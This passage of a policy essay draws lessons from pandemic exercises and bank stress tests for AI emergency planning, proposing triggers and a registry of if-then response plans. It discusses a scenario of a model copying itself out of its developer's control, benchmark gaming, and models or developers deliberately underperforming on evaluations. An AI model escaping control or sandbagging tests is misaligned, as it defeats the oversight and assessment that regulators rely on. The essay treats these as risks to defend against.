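| February 2017 | Ministers discuss pandemic influenza but not the exercise's main conclusion |
| March 2017 | The government sets up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board |
| Early 2018 | The board's original deadline passes |
| April 2018 | Two ministers set out another twelve months of work |
| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board doesn't meet |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons are still incomplete |

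Officials had moved staff from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the EU without a deal. The Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. But the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff for Yellowhammer, so it could prepare for an emergency when it wanted to. One likely reason for the difference is that leaving the EU had a date, unlike a pandemic. The assumed date in a schedule stress test could help, if ministers treat it as a deadline.

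The board did finish a draft pandemic bill, which probably helped ministers get the Coronavirus Act through Parliament quickly. An exercise can therefore shorten a policy's lead time even if the government ignores most of its lessons.

In February 2016, another British exercise, Alice, rehearsed an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS and produced twelve actions. The health department did not assign them to anyone. Officials never completed one of them, a briefing on South Korea's response to MERS. South Korea had built up its laboratories after its MERS outbreak and was able to detect Covid-19 cases in January 2020.

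Even if the British government had acted on every lesson, it would have had gaps in its preparations, because no British exercise had rehearsed mass testing or a lockdown. Similarly, a country could fix everything that went wrong in the AI exercise Robot Insurgency and still be unprepared for a failure that no scenario had included.

The American exercise Crimson Contagion ran from January to August 2019. Officials from more than a dozen federal agencies, several states and hospitals faced a simulated influenza pandemic expected to make 110 million Americans ill. In the US health department's draft report, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, officials warned that the federal government had too little money set aside for a severe pandemic. They were also unsure whether states could redirect existing grants. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump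 administration did little about many of the lessons.

That criticism is fair, but officials had little time. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, about five months after the exercise ended and the same month Britain's outbreak began. Congress could hardly have created a new fund in that time through its normal procedures. The longer record is more damning. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 multi-agency federal exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, but the agencies didn't routinely study the results together to find out why the same problems recurred.

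### Why the banks acted

| | 2009 bank test | Exercise Cygnus |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Ten named banks | A board chaired jointly by two departments |
| Deadline | Six months after the results | Early 2018 |
| If they missed it | The Treasury would supply the capital | Ministers set a later date |
| Money | Private investors, with public money in reserve | Too few staff and resources |
| Publication | Each bank's result | Many organisations that needed the report couldn't get it |

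Cygnus had an owner and a deadline on paper, but these weren't enough. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry he had been reassured that there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". Almost a year before he took office, a senior official had warned that the programme lacked resources. A board with a work plan can look like progress to a busy minister, especially if nobody outside government can check the work.

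The bank test's result was also easier to act on, because it was a single amount of money and regulators already had power over the banks. In Cygnus the government was testing itself, and nobody could order it to act. Most of the weaknesses found in AI exercises, such as the shortage of independent experts, are also the government's own, so the pandemic exercises are the closer precedent. A developer's safety plan is more like a bank's capital, because a regulator with the right powers could set a standard and enforce it.

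The Inquiry recommends that governments publish a report within three months of an emergency exercise, and within six months an action plan that names who will take each step. For the European AI exercises, an entry in such a plan might read: "The national cybersecurity agency will survey the hundred most exposed public systems by 30 June, with a budget of €5 million, and report the result to parliament." The UK government has said it will implement its response to the Inquiry and monitor its commitments. But the recommendation exempts exercises kept secret for national security reasons, and that exemption could cover most exercises about AI.

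### Have governments used the AI exercises?

The British government has gone furthest in building AI scenarios into ordinary planning. Its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wants the 2026 scenarios to become a "shared baseline" for all departments, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). In its guidance, the government suggests that departments test their plans against each scenario, look for changes that would help in several of them, and decide what to monitor. Departments can also choose a preferred future for 2030 and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

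At least one department, the health department, has taken the exercises seriously enough to adapt the scenarios, but that doesn't show that it changed any policy. Better evidence would be a published plan that states what failed, in which scenario, and what the department changed as a result.

In other countries, the clearest sign of official interest is attendance at exercises such as the Canadian workshop, the European sessions and Red Kraken. Attendance may also have effects that counting citations in laws and budgets would miss. For example, a minister who spent two hours in a game unable to assess FlowGPT might hire an AI expert the following month without mentioning the exercise.

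The report on the Canadian workshop took at least nine months to publish, three times the limit the Inquiry recommended. At the pace of early 2026, the length of software tasks AI can do grows about eightfold in nine months.

A legal requirement would make exercises less dependent on a minister's interest. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should also require them to price the most severe AI risks. A finance ministry could then compare the estimated loss with the cost of preventing it. The estimates would be rough because insurers have no record of AI disasters, but they would be easier to put in a budget than a list of concerns.

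### What the AI companies are rehearsing

Curi (2026) reported on 9 October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately preparing for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. The event they considered most likely was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

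According to Curi, the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress quickly. The executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. They assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down. The rehearsals therefore seem designed largely to protect the companies' influence over future law, and thereby their ability to keep developing AI.

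The companies may still be preparing for the emergency itself. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Educating Congress could also be useful, since legislators who have never discussed rogue AI agents may pass a bad law in a panic. One bipartisan proposal would require a "kill switch" for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system.

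Chatham House, a British think tank, studied the financial crisis, Covid-19 and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. It found that a crisis can make bold laws possible for a short time, but that governments usually respond through institutions they already have. If officials start drafting laws only after a disaster, AI companies' proposals may be the only detailed ones available. Governments could avoid this by using their own exercises to prepare draft laws, as Britain did for a pandemic.

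### From a signal to an action

RAND's two example triggers are meant only to make planners reconsider a slow timeline, but a government could attach an action to a trigger. Suppose it passes strict testing rules that take effect once AI has substantially automated more than half of the research at any leading developer. The times below are assumptions, but the 90 days match New York's quarterly reports and the 77 days match the eleven weeks METR spent assessing Anthropic.

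| Stage | Time | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports its figure | Up to 90 days | It measures the share in a way that keeps it below half |
| Outside experts check it | 77 days | The developer withholds the best evidence |
| Ministers activate the rules | 28 days | They disagree about what the figure means |
| Developers comply | 30 days | The regulator has no trained inspectors |

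The whole process could take 225 days, or more than seven months. If AI research is moving at twice its earlier pace, then before the rules had any effect, developers would make progress that once took almost fifteen months.

The first stage is probably the weakest, because the result depends so much on the measure. By Google DeepMind's October figures, the company is past 50 per cent if regulators count the code AI writes, but at about 12 per cent if they count the changes AI makes without help. Neither measure covers all of AI research, and a government that let developers choose the measure would probably get the lower figure.

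The government could cut the delay to 54 days. Developers would report within three days of crossing the threshold. Outside experts would start work at a warning level of 30 per cent, so confirming the final step would take only two weeks. Ministers would then have seven days to stop the rules from taking effect automatically. Developers would still have thirty days to comply.

This is close to the automatic "trip wire" that RAND warns against, although ministers could still stop it. Banking already has a similar trigger. According to Chatham House, regulators began scoring the largest global banks after the financial crisis, and a bank that exceeds a set score automatically gets closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Regulators can calculate those scores from data that banks already report, but there is no agreed way to measure the automation of research. An automatic response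 is therefore safer if it is moderate and easy to reverse, such as extra testing, than if it shuts a company down.

Even a perfect trigger needs a plan for what to do once it is met. Participants in Robot Insurgency told Smith and colleagues that the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for such a plan.

### A registry of if-then plans

The leading developers already have triggers in their own safety policies, but other organisations can't easily see how a developer would respond, or plan around it. Isaak Mengesha, in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, proposes a Scenario Response Registry to fix this. It would work as follows:

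1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what staff and money they have set aside for it.
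3. A public body compares the plans, points out gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. The organisations practise the plans in regular exercises, and the panel updates the scenarios with what they learn.

Suppose the escaped model is running on rented servers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to disconnect them within an hour. The provider plans to disconnect a customer only if the national cybersecurity agency requests it. The agency plans to wait for the developer to prove that it owns the model, which takes two days. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but together they leave the model running for two days. The public body could notice this by comparing the three written plans, and the agency could agree in advance to accept a quicker form of proof.

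Filing plans costs money and limits a company's freedom to change course, so Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power, or eligibility for government contracts, for example. Organisations could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met, which would give the registry some of the force of the bank test. The simplest version needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises, and could begin in one country or industry.

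Mengesha supports the proposal with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people stopped contributing when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was. The registry would only partly solve that problem, because companies would know how others intended to respond but might still disagree about how much AI research can be automated safely.

The main weakness is that an organisation can file an impressive plan it cannot or will not carry out. Britain's pandemic planning went wrong in much the same way, which fits Mengesha's warning about false confidence. Unannounced drills would help. For example, if a cloud provider promises to disconnect a customer within an hour, the public body can set up a test account and time the disconnection.

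### False alarms, gaming and secrecy

People stop taking triggers seriously if they often go off when there is no danger. Suppose developers release 40 advanced models a year, one of which is dangerous. A test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones would produce about three alarms a year, only one of them real. If a second test with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes had to confirm each alarm, about nine in ten alarms would be real, but the chance of missing the dangerous model would rise from 10 to 19 per cent. A sensible compromise is to let one test trigger a meeting and require both before imposing restrictions.

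Companies may also try to influence the measurements. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking, different from the one it released. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed to it didn't know this at the time. Both companies wanted high scores, whereas a developer facing a regulatory threshold would want a low one. RAND recommends independent evaluators who keep some tests secret and replace them often. Secret questions make it harder to train a model for the test, but they don't stop a model or its developer from deliberately underperforming. To guard against that, evaluators also need to see how the developer uses the model in its own work.

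Secrecy is harder to resolve. A registry of how hospitals and power companies would respond to an attack would be very useful to an attacker, so Mengesha would publish the scenarios but restrict access to the plans. But Britain's pandemic exercises show that too much secrecy is also harmful. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, learned of Exercise Alice only in 2022, and its chief executive told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that knowing about the quarantine issue would have changed local planning. A government could publish the number of gaps, who is responsible for each and when the fix is due, while keeping the technical details confidential. Parliament could then see if an agency was a year late in fixing a gap.

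Finally, a government might keep emergency powers after the danger has passed. Chatham House notes that authority tends to concentrate in a crisis, and that critics of the response to the 2008 crash think it entrenched unelected experts and regulators. An AI trigger could also entrench officials if they alone decide when the emergency is over. The law that creates the trigger should set an end date for the powers, for example 90 days after activation, and require a parliamentary vote to extend them. The bank test is an encouraging precedent because the Treasury closed its emergency capital programme within a year, while the annual stress tests continued because Congress voted for them.
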